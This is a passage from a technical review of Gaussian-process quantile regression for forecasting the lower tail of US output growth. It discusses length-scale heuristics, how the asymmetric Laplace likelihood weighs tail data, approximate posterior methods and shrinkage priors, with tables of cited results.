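The two kernels' results never differ by more than 0.014, and neither kernel is consistently better. A linear model gave the best one-quarter forecasts in calm times. Both kernels beat the benchmark significantly only at the two-year horizon.

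Chernis and colleagues conclude that interactions between factors are not an important kind of nonlinearity in these data. The two-factor rows support this conclusion. The four-factor rows are weaker evidence because the multiplicative model there used four basis functions per factor, while the additive model used eight. A multiplicative model with eight factors would have needed 65,536 basis functions even at four per factor, so they did not run it.

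For output growth alone, the evidence is weaker. The best one-quarter model over the full period had two factors, an additive kernel, and constant volatility. It beat the benchmark by about 7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Before 2008, nearly all the Gaussian-process models performed about as well as the linear one.

The factor model gained a lot from including the pandemic, even though it falls back on its prior mean in unfamiliar territory. It has no separate linear part, so its functions return to zero there. Its basis functions are sine waves that all equal zero at a boundary, which Chernis and colleagues place at 1.2 times the largest absolute value of the principal components (a first estimate of the factors). The model therefore damps an extreme factor value, whereas a linear model passes it on to every series in full proportion. Damping would help after a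 collapse, while the extreme values are still among the lags. That fits the finding by Chernis and colleagues that the Gaussian-process forecasts of output were visibly tighter around the outcomes in the calmer years from 2021 to 2023. Damping would not help forecast the start of a slump, and GP-QR would damp less because it keeps its linear part.

### The median heuristic and large data sets

The usual shortcut for choosing a single length scale is the median heuristic, which sets ℓ to the median distance between all pairs of observations. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) gives it in squared form,

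ℓ² = median of ‖x − x̃‖²,

and shows that the result is roughly twice the sum of the predictors' variances. For standardised predictors that is 2 per predictor, so ℓ grows with the square root of their number. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) reports that length scales growing more slowly than this tend to perform badly. Both works, like Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, study tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution, not regressions. Garreau and colleagues call the heuristic a safe choice in many circumstances but say there is little theory to explain why.

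Setting the length scale without using the outcomes is a limitation when forecasting tails, because the 5% quantile gets the same length scale as the median even if one bends sharply and the other is straight.

The heuristic also works poorly when there are many predictors. With 200 independent, standardised, normally distributed predictors, the squared distance between two quarters has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 40. If ℓ² = 400, the kernel is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, at the mean squared distance, 0.58 one standard deviation above it and 0.64 one standard deviation below. So every quarter is about equally similar to every other. With two predictors, the middle two-thirds of pairs would have kernel values from about 0.27 to 0.88.

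Expanding the exponential shows what kind of function is left. Since ‖x − x̃‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x̃‖² − 2x′x̃, and ‖x‖² is close to 200 in every quarter,

k(x, x̃) ≈ 0.61 · exp(x′x̃/400) = 0.61 · (1 + x′x̃/400 + …).

The first term is the kernel of a constant, and the second is the kernel of a linear function of the predictors. The constant accounts for about 61% of the prior variance of g and the linear function for about 30%. The remaining 9% covers squares, interactions and all other nonlinear terms, so adding this Gaussian process to a linear quantile regression mostly adds a second linear regression.

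Real macroeconomic series are correlated. Chernis and colleagues draw their series from FRED-QD, a database of 248 quarterly US series, and cite an earlier finding that it has seven or eight common factors. Correlation leaves the average squared distance between quarters at 400 but makes the distances vary more, because a quarter that is unusual in one series tends to be unusual in many. If eight equally strong factors accounted for half the variance of the 200 predictors, the standard deviation of the squared distance would rise from 40 to about 100, and the range of kernel values would widen to 0.53–0.69.

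Suppose 100 of the 200 predictors stand three standard deviations from their means in a crisis quarter. The average squared distance between that quarter and an ordinary one is about 1,200, which gives a kernel value of 0.22, compared with 0.61 between two ordinary quarters. So the heuristic can still separate crises from ordinary quarters in a large data set, but it blurs the differences among ordinary quarters.

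Hauzenberger and colleagues use a different version of the heuristic. They set 1/ℓ² to the median of 1/‖x − x̃‖, where the distance is not squared. A typical kernel value is then exp(−d/2), where d is the median distance. For 200 independent predictors, d is 20 and the kernel is about 0.00005, so the values of g in different quarters are practically independent. Each quarter gets something close to its own dummy variable, which doesn't help forecast a new quarter. The two versions fail in opposite ways, but under both, linear terms produce nearly all of the forecast in every new quarter, whether or not it resembles past ones. Hauzenberger and colleagues avoid the worst of this by considering values of 1/ℓ² from 0.1 to 2 times the heuristic one. At the bottom of that range, the typical kernel value is 0.37, which is usable.

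### Estimating the length scale instead

A forecaster can instead estimate the length scale from the outcomes. Nicolas and Le Maître choose the length scales, the prior variance and the scale of the asymmetric Laplace likelihood by optimisation for each τ they fit. The 5% quantile of growth can then have a short length scale and the median a long one. But in 203 quarters, only about ten outcomes fall below the 5% quantile, and those ten may have to determine a length scale for each predictor. Sharing length scales across values of τ would give steadier estimates but would impose the median's smoothness on the tail.

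When researchers estimate the length scale for macroeconomic averages, they often get a long one. Marcellino and Pfarrhofer (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric methods for macroeconomic forecasting*, fitted a Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. The curve had clear bends when they fixed 1/ℓ² at 1, but was close to a straight line when they estimated the length scale.

Estimation does not solve the problem of many predictors. When Marcellino and Pfarrhofer enlarged their US models from 4 series to 19, with four lags of each, the Gaussian-process forecasts of inflation and unemployment got worse, which they attributed to overfitting. Their kernel has one length scale for all 76 lagged values, so it cannot give less weight to the irrelevant ones. For GDP growth, they found that no nonlinear model improved the forecasts much over the full hold-out period. In recessions, however,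 the larger Gaussian-process models had left-weighted CRPS values up to almost 10% lower than the linear benchmark's. This is encouraging for tail forecasting, but scoring only recessions favours any model that is generally more pessimistic.

Hauzenberger and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of length-scale choices. Their vector autoregression, which forecasts several series jointly from their past values, gives each series two nonlinear functions, one of its own lags and one of the other series' lags. Each function has its own length scale and prior variance, so the kernel is additive across the two groups of lags and multiplicative within each. The kernel also scales the prior covariance between two quarters by the product of their error standard deviations. If the error standard deviation triples in a crisis, so does the prior standard deviation of g, and two crises share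 more information than they otherwise would. The version of GP-QR with a constant λ and a standard kernel has no comparable scaling.

They forecast the years 2000 to 2019 with 8, 16, 32 and 64 series. The table shows the total log predictive density for GDP growth minus that of a linear eight-series model with time-varying volatility. Positive numbers mean the Gaussian process did better. Each cell gives the range over the four model sizes.

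| Volatility | Estimated from the data | Range of length scales | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Length scale and prior variance | Median heuristic | −8.5 to −7.0 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Constant | Length scale | Median heuristic | −2.4 to −0.3 | 2.8 to 5.9 |
| Constant | Length scale | Fixed | −5.0 to 0.1 | 2.1 to 4.5 |
| Time-varying | Length scale and prior variance | Median heuristic | −7.1 to −4.4 | −9.4 to −4.9 |
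| Time-varying | Length scale | Median heuristic | −7.7 to −4.6 | −14.5 to −10.4 |
| Time-varying | Length scale | Fixed | −7.2 to −2.2 | −13.9 to −9.8 |

Every Gaussian-process model with time-varying volatility forecast GDP growth worse than the linear benchmark. With constant volatility, they all beat the benchmark one year ahead, but the largest gain, 5.9, was only about 8% more probability density on the actual outcome in an average quarter. Hauzenberger and colleagues' good overall results came from forecasting inflation and interest rates.

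The median heuristic made no consistent difference to forecast accuracy. The alternative is a fixed range for 1/ℓ², from 0.1 to 2, whatever the number of predictors. In the 64-series model, the function of other series' lags has 315 predictors, and even at 0.1 the kernel between two typical quarters is around exp(−31), so the function can contribute almost nothing to a forecast. Yet with time-varying volatility, the fixed-range version predicted GDP growth slightly better than the heuristic version (−5.8 against −6.2 for one quarter, and −9.8 against −14.5 for one year). Nonlinear effects of other variables on average growth apparently added little to the forecasts. The estimated length scales fit this, since the effects of other series' lags looked closer to linear than those of a series' own lags.

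Only some of these results apply to GP-QR, because both the factor model and the vector autoregression describe the mean of growth and get its tails from the error distribution. The formula for a new point is the same, and so are the effects of crowded distances and of additive kernels. The findings about interactions and curvature may not carry over. For example, if tight credit and high debt together raise the volatility of growth without changing its average, they interact strongly in the 5% quantile but not in the mean.

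Unfamiliar quarters also affect the two kinds of forecast differently. In a model of the mean, uncertainty about g widens the forecast distribution, which pushes the 5% forecast further below the mean. With an error variance of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the 5% forecast is about 1.7 points below the mean in a familiar quarter and 2.3 points below it in an unprecedented one. In GP-QR, the same uncertainty is about the quantile itself. Reporting the posterior mean of the 5% quantile averages over that uncertainty, so the forecast stays on the line however large the uncertainty is.

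## How much the data say about a tail, and how the posterior is computed

A prior's influence on a 5% quantile, relative to its influence on a median, depends on the scale λ of the asymmetric Laplace likelihood and on the shape of the data. Under one common choice of λ, the prior has no more influence at 5% than at the median, even though few outcomes land in the tail.

Take the data alone first. In a large sample of n independent outcomes, the sample τ-quantile has a variance of about

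τ(1 − τ)/(n f²),

where f is the density of the outcomes at the quantile. For normal outcomes with a variance of 1, this comes to 1.6/n at the median, 4.5/n at τ = 0.05 and 13.9/n at τ = 0.01. The density is low in the tail, so few outcomes lie close enough to the quantile to help locate it. A forecaster would need nearly three times as many quarters to estimate the 5% quantile as precisely as the median, and almost nine times as many for the 1% quantile.

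### How the posterior weighs the data

GP-QR doesn't use that formula. Its posterior weights the prior and the data by how sharply the log-prior and the log-likelihood curve. Suppose n quarters have predictors so similar that they share one quantile, q. Each outcome contributes τ/λ to the slope of the log-likelihood when it is above q and −(1 − τ)/λ when it is below, so raising q past an outcome lowers the slope by 1/λ. Near the quantile there are about n·f outcomes per unit of distance, so the slope falls at a rate of n·f/λ. Nava and Sigrist prove that this curvature determines the spread of the posterior in large samples, even when the asymmetric Laplace density fits the data badly.

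If q has a normal prior with variance v, the prior's curvature is 1/v. The data's share of the weight in the posterior mean is then roughly

(n f/λ) / (n f/λ + 1/v),

and the prior mean gets the rest. With 20 similar quarters, v = 0.25, λ = 1 and normal outcomes, the data get 67% of the weight at the median, 34% at 5% and 12% at 1%. With these settings the prior does dominate in the tails.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of λ is the mean check loss. For normal outcomes with a variance of 1, the mean check loss at the true quantile equals f exactly, so estimating λ makes f/λ equal to 1 at every τ. The data then get 83% of the weight at the median, at 5% and at 1%, although tail data are much noisier than central data.

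That equality is special to the normal distribution. If outcomes instead follow a Laplace distribution with density ½·exp(−|y|), which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, f/λ is 1/(1 − log 2τ) for τ up to one half. This ratio is 1 at the median, 0.30 at 5% and 0.20 at 1%, so the prior regains some of its influence in the tails. The table gives the data's share of the weight in each case, again with 20 quarters and v = 0.25.

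| Outcomes | λ | τ = 0.50 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fixed at 1 | 67% | 34% | 12% |
| Normal | Estimated | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Laplace | Estimated | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal | Matched to the sampling variance | 76% | 53% | 26% |

The last row shows the weights that would reflect the actual noise in the data. For normal outcomes, fixing λ at 1 gives tail data too little weight, and estimating λ gives them too much.

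Outcomes in the tail have little effect on the estimate of λ. At τ = 0.05 with normal outcomes, about 80% of the mean check loss comes from outcomes above the quantile, so ordinary quarters largely determine how much weight the model gives to bad ones. Fixing λ at 1 avoids this but makes the weights depend on the units. If one standard deviation of growth is 2.5 percentage points, measuring growth in percentage points instead of standard deviations, and rescaling the prior to match, raises the data's weight at τ = 0.05 from 34% to 56%.

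How strongly the prior affects a tail therefore depends on the scale λ and the shape of the data. The left tail of US growth, with its occasional deep slumps, probably resembles the Laplace case more than the normal one. If so, the prior matters more for growth-at-risk than for the median, but the difference is smaller than a calculation with λ = 1 would suggest. The scale may also need to differ between quarters. Nicolas and Le Maître keep it constant but cite 2022 work by Picheny and co-authors that gives the scale its own Gaussian-process prior, so that a volatile quarter can have a larger λ and carry less weight.

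### The right centre and the wrong width

Sriram and co-authors' 2013 proof shows that the posterior centres on the true quantile in large samples, but it does not show that the posterior has the right width. With standard normal outcomes, an estimated λ and a flat prior, the posterior variance of the quantile is 1/n at every τ, while the sampling variance of its estimate is 4.5/n at τ = 0.05. A nominal 95% interval would therefore cover the true quantile about 88% of the time at the median, 65% at τ = 0.05 and 40% at τ = 0.01.

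Simulations show the same failure. In *A Bayesian scale-mixture power-asymmetric model for quantile regression*, Rawat, Yadav and Prajapati (2026) fitted linear quantile regressions to samples of 1,000 observations. When the errors were asymmetric Laplace, the 95% intervals covered the true quantile 90–96% of the time. When the errors followed a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, coverage at τ = 0.90 and 0.95 fell to between 53% and 82%. Citing Yang, Wang and He (2016), they explain that the posterior is too narrow when the likelihood is wrong, and that its spread needs an adjustment.

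The usual adjustment is a sandwich correction, which squares the posterior variance under a flat prior, λ/(n f), and multiplies the result by n τ(1 − τ)/λ². The scale λ cancels, leaving the sampling variance, τ(1 − τ)/(n f²). In Nava and Sigrist's simulations, with 100 groups of 100 observations each, the corrected 90% intervals for the group effects had the right coverage under both normal and Student-t noise. But the correction only widens the interval. It doesn't move the forecast, so any error from weighting the prior and the data wrongly remains.

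Calibrating λ also changes the forecast. The posterior variance matches the sampling variance if λ = τ(1 − τ)/f. For normal outcomes, this value is 0.63 at the median, 0.46 at 5% and 0.37 at 1%, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimates of λ are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.03. Fasiolo and co-authors calibrate the scale for spline-based quantile regression in their qgam software, published in 2021.

Calibration is hard with little data because f at the quantile is hard to estimate. Nava and Sigrist tried calibrating by raising the likelihood to a power α, which amounts to replacing λ with λ/α. They chose α by splitting the data and treating the estimates from one part as the truth. The method didn't work, probably because those estimates had errors about as large as the intervals they were meant to calibrate. Calibration would be even harder in a sample with ten outcomes below its 5% quantile.

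### Likelihoods with an adjustable tail

Another remedy replaces the asymmetric Laplace density with one that can fit the data. In November 2026 Rawat and colleagues proposed a density proportional to

exp(−(ρ(ε)/λ)^r),

where ρ is the check loss. With r = 1 it is the asymmetric Laplace density, with r = 2 it consists of two halves of normal curves, and with r below 1 it has heavier tails. The τ-quantile of the error is zero for every r. They also built a heavy-tailed version, in which each observation has its own random scale. The chance of an extreme error then falls roughly with the fourth power of its size, not exponentially.

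The power and heavy-tailed likelihoods lose the exact match between the log-likelihood and the check loss that the asymmetric Laplace likelihood has. Rawat and colleagues prove that if the errors have the same distribution at all predictor values, but not the assumed one, the slopes are still right in large samples but the intercept can shift. The fitted line is then a quantile at a different level. With Student-t errors and a target of τ = 0.99, the power version converges to the 0.945 quantile and the heavy-tailed version to the 0.973 quantile. Under the power version, a loss meant to occur once in 100 days would occur about once in 18 days. If volatility changes with the predictors, as it does for US growth, the slopes can shift too. The asymmetric Laplace likelihood avoids both shifts as long as the true quantile is linear.

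These shifts can make the estimates much less accurate. In the simulations with Student-t errors at τ = 0.95, the power version's squared error was 10.9 times that of the asymmetric Laplace model, and its 95% intervals covered the true quantile only 7% of the time. The heavy-tailed version had almost the same squared error as the asymmetric Laplace model.

Rawat and colleagues then forecast daily losses on an Indian bank-share index, the Brazilian stock index and the Indian rupee. Their predictors were the previous day's loss, its square and the volatility of the last 20 days. They fitted each model to the first 80% of the days and scored it on the rest. Because the outcome is a loss, a high τ corresponds to the tail of large losses. The table gives quantile scores relative to the asymmetric Laplace model.

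| Series | Likelihood | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.97 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian banks | Power | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 0.959 (provisional) |
| Indian banks | Heavy-tailed | 1.082 | 1.049 | 1.016 | 0.967 |
| Brazil | Power | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| Brazil | Heavy-tailed | 1.063 | 1.026 | 1.022 | 0.966 |
| Rupee | Power | 0.991 | 0.993 | 1.018 | 1.095 (provisional) |
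| Rupee | Heavy-tailed | 1.075 | 1.041 | 1.033 | 0.981 |

The heavy-tailed likelihood improved all three forecasts at the 99% level, but only the Brazilian gain was statistically significant (p = 0.006, compared with 0.13 and 0.43 for the other two). At the other levels, it always did worse than the asymmetric Laplace model. The power version had small gains in ten of the twelve cases.

Those gains may be partly due to luck. Volatility fell in the test period, and in all twelve cases losses exceeded the asymmetric Laplace forecast less often than they should have. A likelihood that sets high quantiles a little lower would score better in such a period even if it estimated them no better. The heavy-tailed version's advantage is much clearer for full density forecasts, where it had the best log score in all twelve cases. Someone who only needs growth-at-risk has little reason yet to give up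 the asymmetric Laplace likelihood. The evidence also comes from linear models with at least 3,584 training days, about 36 of them beyond the 99% level, which is more tail data than any quarterly growth series has.

### Simulating the posterior

The most direct way to compute the posterior mean of g, which has no formula here, is to simulate. Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC, draws each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of the others. It suits this likelihood because an asymmetric Laplace error is a normal error with a random mean and variance:

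ε = λ·(aV + √(bV)·Z), with a = (1 − 2τ)/(τ(1 − τ)) and b = 2/(τ(1 − τ)).

Here V is exponential with mean 1 and Z is standard normal. At the median, a = 0 and b = 8, while at τ = 0.05, a = 18.9 and b = 42.1. Kozumi and Kobayashi built a sampler on this representation in 2011. For GP-QR, written as a regression with coefficients β and γ, one round of the sampler goes as follows.

1. Take the current Vₜ as known and subtract λaVₜ from growth in each quarter. What remains is a regression with normal errors of known variance λ²bVₜ, so β and γ have a joint normal distribution. Draw them from it.
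2. Compute each quarter's error eₜ from the new coefficients and draw a new Vₜ given that error. Its distribution is a standard one, the generalised inverse Gaussian.
3. Draw λ and any unknown scales in the priors, then return to the first step.

After thousands of rounds, the average of the draws approximates the posterior mean. Each quarter's weight in the fit is its precision, one over its random error variance. Given the quarter's current error eₜ, this precision averages 1/(2λ|eₜ|), so a quarter one point from the fitted quantile gets, on average, five times the weight of a quarter five points away.

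With enough draws, simulation reproduces the posterior at any τ, so it is the standard for judging faster methods, but it is slow. A forecaster who wants 19 quantiles in each of 122 hold-out quarters needs 2,318 fits per model and horizon. In tests by Nava and Sigrist, the Gibbs sampler in the bayesQR package took about 48 seconds for a model of 1,000 grouped observations. At that speed, 2,318 fits would take about 31 hours.

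Other samplers may not help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the usual choice for large models, uses the slope of the log-posterior to propose new values. The slope of the asymmetric Laplace log-likelihood is constant between outcomes and jumps at each one, and Nava and Sigrist warn that this can make samplers that use the slope perform poorly.

### Expectation propagation and variational Bayes

The early shortcuts for GP-QR approximate the posterior by a normal distribution. In 2012, Boukouvalas and colleagues used expectation propagation, which approximates each quarter's likelihood term by a normal curve. The method replaces one curve with the exact term, computes the mean and variance of the result, and adjusts the curve to match them. It repeats this for each quarter in turn until the curves stop changing. The means and variances have exact formulas because the asymmetric Laplace term is exponential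 on either side of its peak. The most extreme levels in the comparison with Takeuchi and colleagues' kernel method were 0.1 and 0.9, so the comparison doesn't show how well expectation propagation works at 5%.

Abeywardana and Ramos proposed a variational method in 2015, based on the same mixture of normals as the Gibbs sampler. Variational Bayes searches a simpler family of distributions for the closest approximation to the posterior, typically a family that treats g and the Vₜ as independent. The method then works much like Gibbs sampling with averages in place of random draws, and it needs far fewer rounds. Ignoring the dependence between g and the Vₜ usually makes the approximate posterior too narrow, in addition to the narrowing caused by the likelihood. Prüser and Huber use variational Bayes for US growth and compare it with MCMC.

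### Repairing the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation is faster still. (It shares only a name with the asymmetric Laplace density.) It finds the mode of the posterior and fits a normal distribution there, with covariance matrix

(K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹,

where K is the prior covariance of g and W is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the mode, the negative of its second derivative. For the asymmetric Laplace likelihood, the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the outcomes themselves, where it doesn't exist. So W is zero and the formula returns K, as if there were no data at all. Widely used packages that depend on this approximation, such as lme4 and R-INLA, do not offer quantile regression with this likelihood for that reason.

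In May 2026 Nava and Sigrist fixed the method by using the curvature of the expected log-likelihood, which has no kinks because it averages over possible outcomes. This curvature is f/λ per observation, and they have two ways to estimate it.

The simpler version of the curvature assumes that the data really are asymmetric Laplace, which makes it equal to the Fisher information, τ(1 − τ)/λ². If λ is estimated, this curvature adjusts to the noise in the data, but its size can still be wrong. For normal outcomes with a variance of 1, the true curvature is 1 at every τ, while the Fisher information is 1.6 at the median and 4.5 at τ = 0.05.

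The alternative estimates f from the outcomes near the fitted quantile:

f/λ ≈ (1/(λ n h²)) · Σ max(h − |yₜ − qₜ|, 0).

Only outcomes within a distance h of the fitted quantile qₜ count, and closer ones count more. A search picks the h at which a parabola best matches the log-likelihood. Tail data are scarce here too. With 203 normal outcomes and h equal to half a standard deviation, about 78 fall in the window around the median and 22 in the one around the 5% quantile. The method also uses one average curvature for all observations, although f is lower in volatile quarters.

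For given kernel parameters and λ, both versions have the same mode and therefore the same forecast. The curvature affects the forecast only through those parameters, which are set by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

Nava and Sigrist compared both versions with a variational Gaussian process on four spatial datasets: two of satellite temperatures, one of house prices and one of forest canopy heights. Each fit used 9,000 observations, with the two map coordinates as predictors. The table gives average quantile scores.

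| Data | τ | Fisher curvature | Estimated curvature | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures, first set | 0.80 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.094 |
| Temperatures, second set | 0.80 | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| House prices | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Canopy heights | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Temperatures, first set | 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Temperatures, second set | 0.95 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
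| House prices | 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Canopy heights | 0.95 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.063 |

Both Laplace versions beat the variational method on every data set at τ = 0.80 but lose to it on every one further into the tail, at 0.95, though the gap for canopy heights is within the noise. The paper's abstract describes the new methods as comparable to or better than MCMC and variational competitors, which fits the results at 0.80 much better than those at 0.95.

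Results on simulated data are similar. With 1,000 observations, two predictors and very heavy-tailed noise, all three methods had an average error of 0.21 at τ = 0.80. At τ = 0.95, the error was 0.44 for both Laplace versions and 0.38 for the variational method. The Laplace methods also estimated the prior variance of the Gaussian process poorly in the tail. In one design with a true variance of 1, the mean squared error of the Fisher version's estimate was 27 at τ = 0.95, against 0.09 for the variational method. Errors that large must be overestimates, because a variance can't be negative. Overestimating the prior variance lets g follow the noise.

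The results closest to the growth problem come from a simpler model without a Gaussian process, in which each of 100 groups has its own quantile. With ten observations per group, an average of only 0.5 per group lie above the 95% quantile. For groups of this size at τ = 0.95, the error under normal noise was 0.29 for the Gibbs sampler and 0.35 for both Laplace versions. Under asymmetric Laplace noise, it was 0.14 for Gibbs, 0.23 for the estimated curvature and 0.26 for the Fisher curvature. Under Student-t noise, the three methods were about equally accurate. The differences nearly vanished with 100 observations per group, and at τ = 0.80 they were negligible even with ten. Part of the sampler's advantage may come from its default priors, because it does not estimate the variance between groups.

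The speed gains are large but not universal.

| Model | Observations | Laplace versions | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups | 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | Gibbs, about 50 seconds |
| 100 groups | 50,000 | 1 to 2 seconds | Gibbs, about 40 minutes |
| Gaussian process, 2 predictors | 1,000 | 3 to 6 seconds | Variational, about 1 minute |
| Gaussian process, 2 predictors | 10,000 | about 3 minutes | Variational, about 11 minutes |
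| Gaussian process, 5 predictors | 10,000 | 40 to 80 minutes | Variational, about 9 minutes |

All these times are for τ = 0.80. With a sample of 203 quarters, the time saved matters mainly when a forecaster has thousands of models to fit. The results at τ = 0.95 are a good reason to check some of the tail forecasts against MCMC.

### A sparse method for simulators

Nicolas and Le Maître reached a usable Laplace approximation by another route in June 2026. Their model represents the quantile function by its values at a small number of inducing points, and the kernel fills in the rest. Between inducing points the function remains uncertain under the prior, and they average the log-likelihood over that uncertainty. The average is smooth, so it has a second derivative. Each observation adds a curvature of

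(1/(λs)) · φ((y − m)/s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the quantile at that observation, given its values at the inducing points, and φ is the standard normal density. Averaged over the observations, this is again an estimate of f/λ, with s in the role of the window width h. The width therefore depends on how far apart the inducing points are, and not on how many tail outcomes are available to estimate f.

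At each step, if most of the remaining uncertainty comes from gaps between inducing points, the algorithm adds a point where it reduces that uncertainty most. Otherwise it runs the simulator again, preferably where the quantile is still poorly known. On a one-dimensional test function, it ended with about 11 inducing points for 300 observations and 21 for 30,000, and its error was at most 7% higher than with the best fixed number. Growth forecasters cannot generate more data, so they can use only the step that adds inducing points, and with 203 quarters they hardly need any.

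The main application is a container ship in uncertain seas. The outcome is the highest vertical acceleration at the bow in half an hour, the predictors are speed and heading, and the target is the 0.9 quantile, which a captain could compare with a safety limit. The rival method, quantile kriging, repeats the simulation 10, 25 or 50 times at each combination of speed and heading, computes the sample quantile there, and interpolates with a Gaussian process. After 500 simulations, the new method's squared error was 1.6 to 2.5 times lower than kriging's. After 2,000, it was 2.8 times lower than kriging's with 10 repetitions and 2.1 times lower than with 25, but about equal to kriging's with 50. GP-QR has a clear advantage here because it can pool information from neighbouring conditions without exact repeats, which economic data lack.

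The ship test doesn't go beyond τ = 0.9, where about 50 of the 500 simulated outcomes lie above the quantile. Nicolas and Le Maître also checked their normal approximation against MCMC at τ = 0.8, using the smoothed likelihood for both. The two were nearly indistinguishable with 10,000 observations and reasonably close with 1,000, but they differed noticeably with 100. Even the sample of 100 had about 20 outcomes above the quantile, while only about 10 of 203 quarters of US growth fall below a 5% quantile forecast.

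## Shrinkage priors on the linear and nonlinear parts

GP-QR has too many unknowns to estimate from the data alone. In Prüser and Huber's application, each quantile has about 200 linear coefficients and, by the end of the sample, 203 basis coefficients, one per quarter. Their first forecast uses only the 81 quarters up to 1991Q1. Even the linear part needs shrinkage, because a quantile regression with 200 coefficients and no penalty fits nearly every growth rate in the sample exactly.

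*Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics* (Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, 2022) quotes a rule of thumb that ordinary quantile regression needs τT/k, the expected number of tail outcomes per coefficient, to exceed 15 or 20. At τ = 0.05, the ratio is only about 2.7 for the regression of Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, which has three coefficients and 40 years of quarterly data, and 0.025 for GP-QR with 403 coefficients and 203 quarters.

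### Six priors in one form

Prüser and Huber compare six shrinkage priors, all of which have the global-local form

βⱼ ~ N(0, ω·ψⱼ).

The global variance ω applies to every coefficient, and the local variance ψⱼ applies only to coefficient j. A small ω shrinks all coefficients towards zero, while a large ψⱼ lets coefficient j avoid this shrinkage. The prior on the basis coefficients γ has the same form with its own ω and ψ, and each quantile level τ has its own set.

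| Prior | Local variance ψ | Many small effects | A few large effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1 for every coefficient | Keeps all of them, reduced by one fraction | Reduces them by the same fraction |
| Minnesota | Variance of growth divided by variance of the predictor | As ridge, for predictors with equal variances | As ridge |
| Lasso | Exponential | Reduces them somewhat more than ridge | Subtracts a roughly constant amount |
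| Normal-gamma | Gamma with shape 0.1 | Shrinks most of them almost to zero | Subtracts less than the lasso |
| Horseshoe | Square of a half-Cauchy variable | Shrinks them almost to zero | Leaves them nearly alone |
| Dirichlet-Laplace | Squared share of a total, times an exponential variable | Shrinks nearly all of them to zero | Keeps a handful |

The lasso is the normal-gamma prior with a shape of 1. Lowering the shape to 0.1, as Prüser and Huber do, raises the chance that a local variance is below one-hundredth of its average from 1% to 53%, but also makes a few local variances very large. The half-Cauchy distribution in the horseshoe has an even heavier tail, so heavy that it has no mean. It gives a coefficient's local standard deviation a 6% chance of exceeding 10. In the Dirichlet-Laplace prior, the coefficients split a fixed total into random shares. With Prüser and Huber's settings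 and many coefficients, the largest share averages about 62%.

The Minnesota prior comes from forecasting with vector autoregressions. It corrects for differences in scale between predictors and shrinks lagged growth less than the other variables. Carriero and colleagues fix ω at 0.04 for lagged growth and 0.01 for everything else. When ω is fixed, adding predictors loosens the prior on the forecast. At 0.01 each, 28 predictors give x′β a prior variance of 0.28 times the variance of growth, and 200 predictors give it twice the variance of growth. That would explain why Prüser and Huber found the fixed version too weak for their data. They also tried a version that estimates ω, which is close to ridge for standardised predictors.

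### One small and one large coefficient

Suppose the data alone put a coefficient at b with a standard error of 1, and that the predictors are uncorrelated. The posterior mean for given variances is then

b · ωψ/(ωψ + 1).

*Horseshoe Prior Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Kohns and Szendrei, 2021) uses the same expression to compare priors. Under ridge, the fraction in that expression is the same for every coefficient. Under the horseshoe with ω = 1, the fraction has a U-shaped prior, with most of its probability near 0 and 1. The horseshoe is named after this shape.

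The table shows posterior means for three values of b. The ridge and lasso priors both have a variance of 1, and the horseshoe has a global standard deviation of 0.1.

| Estimate from the data alone | Ridge | Lasso | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The horseshoe nearly removes the small coefficient and keeps 94% of the large one. Statisticians complain that the lasso shrinks large coefficients too much and leaves too much noise in small ones. It does both here, taking 1.4 off the large coefficient and keeping a third of the small one. The middle row is difficult for the horseshoe because an estimate of 3 could be either signal or noise, and the horseshoe keeps roughly a third of it.

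The global variance ω is usually estimated too, which makes ridge more sensitive to the pattern of effects. If 199 of 200 coefficients are pure noise and one estimate is 6, matching ω to the spread of all 200 estimates gives about 0.18. Ridge then shrinks the estimate of 6 to 0.9. But ridge does well if all 200 true coefficients are 0.5 in size. The total squared error is then 200 without shrinkage, 50 if the forecaster drops every predictor, and 40 under ridge. No single estimate stands out in that case, so a prior designed for a few large effects offers little benefit.

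### What a prior on γ does to the Gaussian process

With a standard normal prior on γ, the nonlinear part g = Zγ has covariance K. If γ instead has prior covariance B, a diagonal matrix with entries ωψₜ, then g has covariance

ZBZ′.

Prüser and Huber call this the implied kernel. The rest of this subsection derives the kernel's consequences from the algebra, not from data.

Under ridge, B is ω times the identity matrix, so the implied kernel is ωK. Ridge therefore changes the prior variance of g but not the correlations between quarters. The weights k*′K⁻¹ used to predict g in a new quarter also stay the same, because ω cancels.

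A horseshoe gives each column of Z its own variance, which changes the shape of the kernel. In the three-quarter example, the financial index is 0 and 0.2 in the calm quarters and 3 in the crisis. Suppose that under the horseshoe the variance is 0.01 for γ₁ and γ₂ and 1 for γ₃, the coefficient that acts almost as a crisis dummy. The next table compares the implied kernel with the one under ridge at ω = 0.25. In the table's last column, the crisis quarter comes first in Z and the crisis coefficient again has a variance of 1.

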